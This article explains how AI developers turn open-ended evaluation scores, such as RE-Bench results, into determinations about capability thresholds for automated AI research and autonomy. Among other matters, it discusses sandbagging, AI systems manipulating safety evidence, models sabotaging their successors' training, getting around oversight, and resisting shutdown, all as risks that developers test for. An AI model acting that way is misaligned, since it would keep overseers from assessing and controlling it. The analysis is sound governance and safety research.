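# How AI developers turn open-ended evaluation scores into capability threshold decisions

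## Why an evaluation score does not settle whether a threshold is crossed

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar documents by May 2024. Anthropic (2026) later described the idea as a conditional promise that the company will bring in stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. That level is called a capability threshold, and developers describe it in words. A determination is a developer's formal statement that a model has or has not crossed a threshold.

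The frameworks began as voluntary policies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research institute, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws that have since built on them. OpenAI now publishes a separate document that maps its practices to the Californian and European rules.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, states that the company's model Astra met its highest threshold for cyberattack capability. OpenAI had earlier said that Astra might meet the threshold, and it decided after gathering more evidence and running additional evaluations (tests of what a model can do). So even for hacking, where an attack on a test system either works or fails, the first results did not settle whether the model had crossed the threshold. This is harder to decide for automated AI research. The thresholds there concern whether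 a model could do the work of whole research teams, or whether AI has sped up the field's progress, and no single test measures either.

### What crossing a threshold sets off

Developers usually address security first. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals the file can remove the developer's restrictions on the model's use. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses a scale of security levels from RAND, an American research institute. Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and level 4 for one that can automate the work of its research teams.

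Google's rules allow a model that has passed one of the main thresholds, which Google calls critical capability levels (CCLs), to be released to customers only after an internal body judges the remaining risk acceptable. The same rule covers high-risk use inside the company, because a model that automates research would do so in-house, possibly long before any customer saw it. The internal body bases its judgment partly on a safety case, which is a checkable argument that the severe risks are now acceptably low. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also applies safeguards throughout a model's life, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

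The consequences of crossing a threshold vary greatly. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement needs stronger security controls. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting this framework by August 2026, after Astra neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

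Anthropic has loosened the link between thresholds and safeguards. According to GovAI, it originally pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026 it has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), once a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic must still let an outside reviewer examine any heavily redacted risk report that covers the model. It also commits to delaying development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. That commitment lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.

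### Why AI research and autonomy are on the list

Automated AI research is an indirect danger because it could make the other dangers on the list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, arrive sooner. Anthropic reasons that it could speed up capability gains so much that every other threat in its policy develops very quickly. OpenAI expects that a major acceleration could be too fast for its present oversight practices, including those that keep the AI system itself under human control. In a later post, summarised in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". It also warned that people may struggle to monitor or direct AI development as AI takes over more of the work.

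A model that does much of a company's research may also do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments. Anthropic therefore wants very high standards of evidence at this threshold, with an explicit check on whether AI systems could have manipulated the evidence.

Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without a person directing them. It worries developers because an autonomous model could do harm without a malicious user. Developers are less settled on how to treat it in their frameworks. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, as research areas, without the formal thresholds it sets for AI self-improvement. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for self-replication into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and speeds up preparation but does not automatically trigger stricter safeguards.

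### Tasks without a right answer

Some tests have a pass mark. For example, a model asked to repair a faulty program passes if the program then works. An open-ended task has no single correct answer, and its result can be better or worse without any natural point at which it becomes good enough. Much of AI research consists of open-ended tasks, such as making a program faster, making a model more accurate, or proposing an experiment worth running.

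Developers score open-ended work in two ways. When a machine can measure the result, such as running time or an error rate, the score is a measurement on a continuous scale. Otherwise, a person or another model reads the work and gives it a judged score, usually against a rubric (a list of what good work should contain). Two people with the same equipment should get about the same measurement, but measurements miss whatever the equipment can't detect. A judge can consider whether an experiment was worth running at all, but the judge's mistakes also affect the score.

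Suppose that a model makes a program for training neural networks run 30 times faster. Even a clear measurement of that speedup would not settle whether the model is "able to replace a researcher".

The speedup alone does not show whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the original program was carelessly written, a competent engineer might have found most of the gain in an afternoon, but the same gain would be startling if specialists had already spent months tuning the program. The score may also come from a typical attempt or from the best of a hundred. The cost of computing matters too, because Anthropic and Google both include a cost condition in their thresholds for automated research. Finally, someone chose the program, decided to improve its speed, and wrote the test that checks whether the faster version still trains a network properly. Such decisions are a large part of a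 researcher's job, and the model did not have to make them here.

Developers also try to test the other parts of the job, but models are uneven. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that OpenAI finds it increasingly hard to pin down a model's overall level of ability, since the same model can beat people at some kinds of work and be difficult to evaluate at others. The work that is difficult to evaluate is plausibly what determines whether a company still needs its researchers.

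When a threshold concerns the pace of progress, developers must also estimate how much a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up that progress. Anthropic points out that doubling productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. A model could therefore save every researcher a great deal of time and still leave the company well short of the threshold.

### The chain from score to determination

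Between a result like the 30-fold speed-up and a formal statement about a threshold lie several steps, and each can fail in its own way:

1. Threshold wording: a phrase such as "dramatic acceleration" allows several readings, so two careful people with the same facts can disagree about whether a model has crossed.
2. Task score: the task may resemble the real work too little, or the testers may fail to get the model's best performance out of it.
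3. Grading: a human or AI grader may reward work that looks good over work that is good.
4. Cut-off: the developer picks a number on one evaluation's scale to count as evidence about the threshold, and that number may correspond poorly to the ability that the words describe.
5. Other evidence: staff surveys and measures of research pace may pick up enthusiasm, new hires or extra computing power and credit them to AI.
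6. Determination: the people who weigh all this may have a stake in the answer, or may lean on whichever piece of evidence is most convenient.

The wording of thresholds has caused trouble in practice. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded in the second revision that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

At OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a score above a cut-off is not enough to determine that a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are levels of performance suggesting that a model *may* have reached a capability threshold. Its determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. Google sets alert thresholds a little below its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) to leave a safety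 margin, and may base them on expert assessments as well as test results. It acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed numbers. It stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in October 2024 and now says that it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

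Writing a threshold as a number would settle whether a model has crossed it, but someone would still have to show that the number is the right one. OpenAI has proposed something close to this for industry-wide limits on very powerful systems, based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Justifying the number would also require knowing what a model with a given perplexity can do, which is the original question.

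### Why a low score proves more than a high one

Many of the tests behind these decisions are rule-out evaluations, in which a low score shows that a dangerous capability is absent but a high score does not show that it is present. For example, a model that could replace an AI researcher could surely speed up a slow training program, so a model that fails at this task cannot replace a researcher. Success is less informative because the task is only one of the things a researcher can do, and many systems that are nowhere near replacing a researcher can also do it.

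A low score shows that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if certain conditions hold. The task must be one that any model with the capability could do. The testers must also try hard to draw out the model's abilities, with good tools, instructions and enough attempts, which is called elicitation. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release. Finally, the model must not be sandbagging, which means performing worse on a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI's framework calls for elicitation that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score.

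Google normally assumes that other people may put more effort into drawing out a capability than its own testers did. It makes an exception for AI research, because it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google itself does. It may therefore also judge these thresholds by how much AI is accelerating its own research. That is a sensible reason to look beyond test scores. Doing so avoids the difficulty of drawing out a capability in tests, but it is also difficult to work out what caused any acceleration.

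OpenAI's procedure is similarly lopsided. If a model scores below the cut-offs on the automated tests, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold and recommend no further action. If the group needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert probing or an outside evaluation.

Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick and easy tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use them to argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests are not enough for a strong argument that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. A trial with laboratory volunteers has no exact counterpart in AI research,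 but the same problem arises there. Once models score near the top of a test (saturation), the developer needs harder tests or a different kind of evidence.

### Declaring a threshold crossed too early or too late

When a score is inconclusive, a developer still has to decide whether the threshold is crossed, and its decision can be too lenient or too strict. Anthropic gave both errors as reasons for abandoning prespecified tests, saying the tests might miss emerging risks or be overly conservative compared with the level of ability that is actually worrying.

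If a company determines too late that a model has a dangerous capability, the model spends some time without the safeguards meant for it. Its weights may be easier to steal than they should be, and the company may let it work more freely on internal research than it otherwise would have. Delay is a particular problem when the capability is AI research, because faster progress means more new capability develops in each month of delay. Waiting for certainty makes this worse. Google defines one of its thresholds by an acceleration that has already taken place, so the faster progress is under way by the time the evidence is conclusive.

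Declaring too early that a threshold has been crossed wastes money and time and weakens a developer's competitive position. Constantin reports that the new monitoring OpenAI introduced around Astra has a computing overhead of about 20%. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, even though this hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The pause followed a series of security incidents rather than a mistaken threshold decision, but it gives some idea of what an unnecessary halt would involve.

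Anthropic argues that excessive caution can also make the world less safe. If one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. This argument is serious, but it also suits a company that would rather not pause. Its strength depends on how far ahead the company is and whether its rivals would continue, which outsiders can rarely check. Credibility is a less self-interested concern. Anthropic had hoped that its determinations would persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty made its public case weak. A false alarm would presumably make the next warning even less persuasive.

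How early a developer should declare a threshold crossed depends on what the declaration requires it to do. When Anthropic was unsure whether its models had passed a threshold, it put the relevant safeguards in place anyway, and it judged the cost of its 2025 protections against chemical and biological weapons to be reasonable. That policy is much harder to sustain when crossing a threshold means halting development or building security against the most capable states, and RAND describes its own highest security level as "currently not possible".

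## What the AI research and autonomy thresholds say

At the end of 2026, Anthropic uses version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July, and Google uses version 3.1 of its framework, published in April. OpenAI's text, the second version of its Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting it, but OpenAI still used it to classify Astra two weeks later. Anthropic is also considering an update to its policy that would preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

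### Replacing researchers, helping them, or speeding up progress

The companies define their AI research thresholds differently. Some are based on whether a model could do researchers' jobs, one on how much a model helps a researcher, and others on the pace of AI progress.

| Threshold | What it measures | How large a change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Replacing staff | All research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost | Anthropic's own staff |
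| Google, automation level 1 | Replacing staff | "Any team" working on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Google's own teams |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | Replacing staff | A "superhuman" research scientist | Human research scientists |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (no longer in force) | Replacing staff | All entry-level AI research work | Entry-level researchers |
| OpenAI, High | Helping staff | A very good mid-career engineer as everyone's assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
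| Anthropic, acceleration | Pace of progress | Twice as fast, observed or expected | The pace without significant help from AI |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | Pace of progress | "Substantially" faster | "Historical rates" |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | Pace of progress | Five times as fast for "several months" | The pace in 2024 |

Anthropic's threshold broadly describes AI systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, excellent research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, because it expects AI systems to be strong there and finds the field easier to assess than the others. It considers the threshold met if either of two conditions holds. One, the substitution condition, is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers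 at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.

Google's automation level 1 is similar. A model reaches it if it can do all the work of "any team" of Google researchers trying to improve AI capabilities, for about the same all-inclusive cost. OpenAI's version is part of its Critical threshold, which describes a model capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI research is fully automated. OpenAI counts this threshold as reached if there is either a "superhuman research-scientist agent", the leading indicator that should appear before progress speeds up, or the speed-up itself, the lagging indicator.

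Anthropic also used to have a much lower threshold. In March 2025 it split its AI research threshold into two levels, and a model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work. The current policy no longer contains that level, but Anthropic asked about it in its staff surveys.

OpenAI's High threshold is about helping researchers rather than replacing them. A model reaches it if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Because the threshold is defined by impact, a model could qualify even if its strengths and weaknesses were quite unlike an engineer's. OpenAI regards High as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By that point, the company wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security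 that a Critical model would require.

The remaining thresholds concern how fast AI is improving. Anthropic's acceleration condition requires overall AI capabilities to improve at double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI. They must also improve at double the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions, over at least three generations of models.

"Double the rate" here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9×. Two such years would give 9 × 9, or 81×, so the rate has doubled when a single year brings 81×. A year that brought 18× would be only about 1.3 times as fast.

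The condition also requires Anthropic to find it plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Plausibility is a fairly low standard of proof. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI progress holds steady only because AI tools are making up for a slowdown elsewhere. This applies even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI, because the trend might continue without accelerating.

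Anthropic can also meet the condition with a forecast, because the text covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company did so in November 2026, when it told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had published an assessment concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the acceleration condition describes a company's rate of progress and need not be true of any model it has already built.

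METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treats crossing this threshold as an early warning, not a sign that a catastrophe is close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Google's acceleration level 1 applies only after people have used a model to speed up AI development and AI progress has, as a result, become substantially faster than its historical rates. OpenAI's lagging indicator also requires an actual speed-up rather than a forecast of one, but quantifies it. The model must cause a "generational model improvement" in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and do so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the example of the step from its o1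 model to o3 being sped up to four weeks.

### Words that allow opposite answers

Google doesn't say how large a speedup counts as "substantially." Most people would call a 1.5-fold speedup in AI progress substantial, since three years' worth of progress would take two. But Google recommends strict security at this level because anyone with unrestricted access to such a model could become significantly better at building more powerful ones, and someone who considers that reason might look for a much bigger speedup. A 1.5-fold speedup would fall short of both OpenAI's factor of five and Anthropic's factor of two.

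The phrase "historical rates" leaves open which period to use. Suppose a developer's models gained 8 points a year for four years on a capability index, which combines many test results into one number, then 15 points a year for two years, and now gain 20. The current pace is two and a half times that of the first four years but only a third faster than that of the two years after that, a difference that might just be normal variation. Google also does not specify whether the history is its own or the whole field's. Anthropic avoids most of this by using the fastest extended pace without significant AI contributions, although someone still has to decide when those contributions became significant.

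Whether costs are "comparable" depends on which costs are counted. Suppose a research team costs $10 million a year to employ, models could do its work for $30 million, and the experiments need $40 million of computing power whoever runs them. If Google counts only the labour, the models cost three times as much, which few managers would call comparable. If it also counts the experiments, the totals are $50 million for the team and $70 million for the models, and the cost condition is arguably met. The wider count fits the words "all-inclusive" better, but they could also mean only salaries, benefits and office space. Under Anthropic's factor of five, the models would be cheap enough either way.

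Google's phrase "any team" could mean every team or at least one team. A model might be able to do all the work of a team that cleans training data but very little of the work of a team that invents new training methods. That model would have crossed the threshold if replacing one team is enough, but would be well short of it if the model must be able to replace every team. Google recommends very high security because a model that crosses the threshold could quickly lead to far more powerful systems. That reason fits a model that can replace every team much better than one that can clean data. Anthropic's wording doesn't have this ambiguity because it refers to the company's "entire set" of scientists and engineers.

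Whether a model meets OpenAI's High threshold depends heavily on what a "mid-career" engineer is assumed to do. Some can turn a vague goal into a working system in a month on their own, while others with just as much experience mostly carry out tasks that a researcher has specified. A model that reliably finishes well-specified tasks of about a day but fails at longer ones could not replace the first kind of engineer, though it might be better and faster than the second. The word "assistant" suggests the lower standard, while "highly performant" suggests the higher one.

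A "generational improvement" could mean a new release or a certain amount of progress. A company that released a new numbered model every four weeks would satisfy OpenAI's indicator if every release counted as a generation. But if each release brought only a quarter of the gain from o1 to o3, a full generation's worth of progress would take 16 weeks. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of a fifth of the 2024 time, which implies that the same progress took 20 weeks in 2024. Progress would then be only 1.25 times as fast as in 2024, far below the fivefold speed-up in the indicator.

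"Several months" might mean three or six, so people could reasonably disagree about whether a fivefold pace that lasted four months and then fell back to threefold met the indicator. "Sustainably" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the pace has lasted several months or that it could last that long. On the second reading, OpenAI could declare the threshold crossed after one four-week generation if it had good reason to expect the pace to continue.

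Some of these ambiguities matter more than others. Disputes over cost may go away as computing gets cheaper, but the gap between replacing one team and replacing every team could be years of progress.

### How the frameworks cover autonomy

All three companies now connect autonomy with misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, but they look for different things.

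Anthropic's threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Such a system meets the threshold if it could plausibly carry out irreversible sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Because the threshold depends partly on how people use a model, one that meets it while working inside Anthropic's training systems could fall short of it in an isolated test.

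At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument can simply rest on what the models are unable to do. Later it would need to include monitoring, restrictions on the models' access, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment in high-stakes settings as the first of its autonomy threats and assesses it through eight claims, the first being that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The old AI R&D-4 threshold had a related purpose. Anthropic explained in 2025 that the danger at that level generally came from AI systems sabotaging the company from within, and did not depend on anyone stealing them.

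In 2025, OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation, and set formal thresholds only for self-improvement. A capability gets formal thresholds only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not consider its account of how the other two capabilities could cause severe harm developed enough to justify them.

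OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy requires enough independence to carry out one of the harms at its High level, such as a cyberattack. If a model with this capability also reaches High or Critical in one of the categories with formal thresholds, the framework requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. When OpenAI (2026) announced its separate document on legal requirements, it listed loss of control among the risks covered.

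Google's Stealth and Situational Awareness level is a tracked capability level, which marks a risk of significant harm. It sits below the critical capability levels, which mark a risk of severe harm. A model reaches it when it is good enough at reasoning about its own circumstances and getting around basic oversight that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from its own high-risk uses of the model, and may add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

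Google's stealth level is relatively easy to reach because of the words "cannot rule out": a model reaches it even if the tests are inconclusive. Automation level 1 requires that the model can actually do the work, so an inconclusive test leaves open whether the model has reached it. But reaching the stealth level has milder consequences, because Google can accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous.

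### One model under every threshold

At a hypothetical AI company, researchers decide which questions to study and which results to follow up, and a model does all the other work. It writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data and writes up the findings, at about twice the cost of the people who used to do this. AI progress at the company is now 1.6 times as fast as it ever was without significant help from AI, and the company expects that pace to continue.

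The model clearly reaches OpenAI's High threshold, because it helps each researcher far more than an engineering assistant would. It would also have reached Anthropic's old AI R&D-4 level, since entry-level researchers mostly carry out other people's plans.

The model probably does not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold. A speed-up of 1.6 is far below five, and the time people spend choosing directions and reviewing work may keep it from ever getting that high. If choosing and reviewing originally took 40% of a project's time, a model that did everything else instantly would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. To reach a factor of five, people would have to cut their share to a fifth of the original project time or run many more projects at once. Whether the model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" depends on whether choosing what to study is part of a scientist's job. It usually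 is, and OpenAI describes the whole threshold as full automation.

Under Anthropic's current text, the substitution condition fails for the same reason, because the people who choose the directions are among its research scientists. If a handful of executives chose every direction instead, the model could arguably replace everyone with the title of research scientist or research engineer. The acceleration condition fails because 1.6 is less than two. If the company raised its forecast and expected its next models to double the pace, the condition could be met immediately, even though the present model had not changed.

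The result is probably different at Google. Using the model makes progress 60% faster, which is "substantially" faster in the ordinary sense, so the model has arguably reached acceleration level 1. Whether it has reached automation level 1 depends on how "any" is read. The model could replace teams that only carry out directions from above, but teams that decide for themselves what to investigate would still need people.

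So the same model would require stronger security controls at OpenAI. At Google, it would probably lead to a recommendation of security level 3 and a safety case for its use in research. At Anthropic, it would not yet have crossed the AI research threshold, but it might still meet the misalignment threshold because the company would rely on it heavily and give it access to the training of its successors. Anthropic and Google would both need to find out whether the model could hide what it was doing, which is unclear from the description.

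### How late OpenAI's lagging indicator is

OpenAI's lagging indicator cannot confirm a fivefold speed-up until the speed-up has lasted several months, and AI keeps improving at the faster rate in the meantime. Multiplying the elapsed time by the speed-up gives the equivalent amount of progress at the 2024 pace. The table assumes that the pace jumps straight from its 2024 level to five times that, and counts 20 weeks of progress at the 2024 pace as one generation.

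| Meaning of "several months" | Progress before confirmation | Progress beyond the 2024 pace | Generations like o1 to o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | 12 months | About 3 |
| 4 months | 20 months | 16 months | About 4 |
| 6 months | 30 months | 24 months | 6 or 7 |

A May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, puts the figure at roughly three years of progress. It assumes that "several months" means six and that the pace jumps suddenly to fivefold, with no further acceleration. Those assumptions give two and a half years of progress, six months of which would have happened at the 2024 pace anyway. If "several months" means three, the total is a year and a quarter.

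The estimate is still reasonable, because some of the assumptions are generous to OpenAI. If OpenAI needed just five or six weeks after the six months to test its models and confirm the result, the total would reach three years of progress. The pace would also probably rise gradually. If it climbed steadily over a year from the 2024 level to five times that level, that year would add three years of progress, for a total of about five and a half, not counting the testing time. Not all of this is delay, however, because a pace of two or three times the 2024 level doesn't meet the threshold.

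The post also argues that nobody can measure the lagging indicator properly, since OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor a way to compare one with another. That objection is strong, but the related claim that a fivefold speed-up might fall within the existing measurement error is weaker. It relies on an estimate by Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI trends, of how quickly the algorithms for the main phase of training become more efficient. The ends of the estimate's 95% confidence interval, 4.5 and 14.3 months, differ by a factor of about three, which is less than a fivefold change but more than a twofold one. The post compares OpenAI's factor unfavourably with Anthropic's factor of two, but by this measure a doubling would be harder to detect. Data from only a few months would be noisier, though, which could make even a fivefold change hard to confirm.

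Whether the lagging indicator is "too late" depends on whether there is an earlier warning. The High threshold should provide one, but unlike the Critical threshold, it does not require OpenAI to halt development. The leading indicator could trigger that halt earlier, but it has no stated test. The post's author also considers it nearly useless, because once a model does AI research better than the best people, there is no time left to prepare.

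The author would replace both indicators with a limit on METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. OpenAI would halt when the horizon passed two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. This would be clearer than OpenAI's wording, and the company could commit to it in advance. But OpenAI would have to justify the number, as with any cut-off, and the tests would have to include tasks that take people months. The author accepts that two months is somewhat arbitrary and cares more about having a concrete commitment.

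A lagging indicator is useful beside a leading one because research could speed up without any single model being a superhuman scientist. Google expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into researchers' workflows, which a test of one model could miss. A developer that wants to continue could also argue for a long time about whether a model is really "superhuman", but would find it harder to explain away a new generation of models every four weeks. The lagging indicator can also reveal a false alarm. If OpenAI judged a model to be a superhuman scientist and progress barely sped up, it would learn that its test had missed something, or that computing power or human decisions were limiting progress.

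These are reasons to keep the lagging indicator as a backstop, but OpenAI would still need a leading indicator that works earlier than its present one. Anthropic's threshold shows another way to gain time. If progress were twice as fast as before, a six-month wait would bring only as much progress as 12 months at the old pace, and a forecast can remove the wait entirely. But forecasts are much harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that when Anthropic announced it had met its threshold, it did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

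## Scoring research tasks and placing a cut-off

Developers can test a model against an AI research threshold by giving it small machine-learning tasks and measuring how well it does them. The results are in seconds, error rates and percentages, while the thresholds are about replacing research staff or doubling the pace of progress. To relate the results to a threshold, a developer has to put the tasks on a common scale, decide which of the model's attempts count, and set a cut-off. Any of these choices can change whether the same model passes the cut-off.

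### Putting different tasks on one scale

RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2024) is a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a person several hours. In one of them, an agent (a model working on its own with tools such as a command line) has to speed up a program that trains a language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes using RE-Bench to test a model against both of the company's AI research thresholds.

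The agent begins with a starting solution that works but leaves a lot of room for improvement. The task's authors also have a better reference solution, written by a person. RE-Bench places the starting solution at 0 and the reference solution at 1:

normalised score = (agent's score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

An agent that scores 0.5 has closed half the gap between the two solutions, and one that beats the reference solution scores above 1. Google DeepMind shows the results of human participants separately because a score of 1 doesn't represent what people typically achieve in the time allowed.

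The formula makes very different tasks comparable, but its result depends on the units used. Suppose a program takes 300 seconds at the start, the reference solution takes 60 seconds, and an agent gets it down to 15. Measured in seconds, the agent has saved 285 and the reference 240, for a score of 1.19. Measured as a speed-up, the agent has gone from 1× to 20× and the reference from 1× to 5×, for a score of 4.75. The logarithm of the running time, which treats every halving as equally valuable, gives 1.86. If the agent scores 0.5 on each of four other tasks, its average over all five is 0.64 using seconds, 1.35 using speed-up and 0.77 using the logarithm, so the same performance exceeds a cut-off of 1.0 only when this task is measured as a speed-up.

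Anthropic mostly avoids this problem by leaving each task in its own units. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a suite of in-house tasks, most with an expert's reference solution. The scores are speed-ups for two tasks, the share of tests passed for a third, and a forecasting error for a fourth. A reader can see what the model did, but can't compare a 250-fold speed-up with a forecasting error of 5.7 without some other way to relate the two.

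Anthropic rescales the forecasting task for its charts with the formula score = exp(−error/30), where error is the mean squared error of the forecasts. On the hard version of the task, Claude Opus 4.6's error of roughly 5.8 becomes a score of 0.824, and a human expert's error of roughly 5.3 becomes 0.838. Anthropic estimates that the expert's result represents 40 hours of work, but the model looks almost level with the expert on the rescaled axis.

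### Counting the best attempt or the average one

The same agent can speed up a program tenfold in one attempt and break it in the next, so developers run each task many times and have to summarise the results.

Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro a budget of 32 hours per task, split into 16 two-hour attempts. It used five of the seven tasks, leaving out two that require internet access. It ran each task 24 times, drew random samples of 16 runs, and took the best score in each sample. This technique, called bootstrapping, estimates how much the best of 16 would vary if the company repeated the evaluation.

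The choice between best and average can decide the outcome on its own. Suppose that a model's scores on a task have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and follow the bell curve of a normal distribution. The best score rises with the number of attempts:

| Attempts | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.13 |
| 30 | 1.21 |

If the cut-off is 1.0, the model's average score is well below it and its best score from 16 attempts is well above it. Only about 9% of individual attempts reach the cut-off, but the expected best score from seven attempts is just above it. The exact figures would differ for real scores, which rarely follow a bell curve because many runs fail completely and some tasks have a natural ceiling.

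Inconsistency also raises a best-of-16 score. A model with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1 would have an expected best score of 0.88, while a model with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 would reach 1.21. Whether the second model is more dangerous depends on whether its user can tell the good attempts from the bad ones. This is easy when the task is to make a program run fast, because anyone can time 16 programs and keep the fastest, but much harder when the output is a proposal for an experiment.

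Google DeepMind made an exception for the Scaling Law Experiment by averaging the scores from all attempts instead of using the best one. In this task, the agent uses small training runs to work out good settings for a larger one. It never sees its own score, so it could not pick out its best attempt.

Gemini 3 Pro performed about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models on three of the five tasks and roughly doubled their scores on the other two, the Scaling Law Experiment and the task of speeding up a training program. The Scaling Law Experiment score is an average, so the model's typical attempts must have become much better. On the training program task, a few outstanding runs could account for the whole gain.

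Resampling from only 24 runs gives the best run a lot of influence. If the samples are drawn in the usual way, so that a run can appear more than once, about half of them include the best run, and its score becomes the sample's score. The 95% confidence interval extends from roughly the fifth-best run to the best one, and resampling cannot show how good a 25th run might have been.

A rule-out evaluation should score a model by its best attempt, because a low best-of-16 score is much more convincing evidence that the model lacks the capability than a low average. However, a model scored this way reaches the cut-off sooner than it would on its average, often while most of its attempts still fail.

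Anthropic uses different summary scores for different tasks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains that the company ran 30 trials of every evaluation and in most cases reported the maximum. For the language-model training task, however, it reports the average speed-up. In another task, the agent has to build software that helps a weaker model play a text-based game, and the cut-off is 0.9. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a best score of 0.975 but a mean below 0.9, and counted the cut-off as crossed. Opus 4.6's mean also passed 0.9, so using the mean would have placed the crossing one model generation later.

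### Human hours as a yardstick

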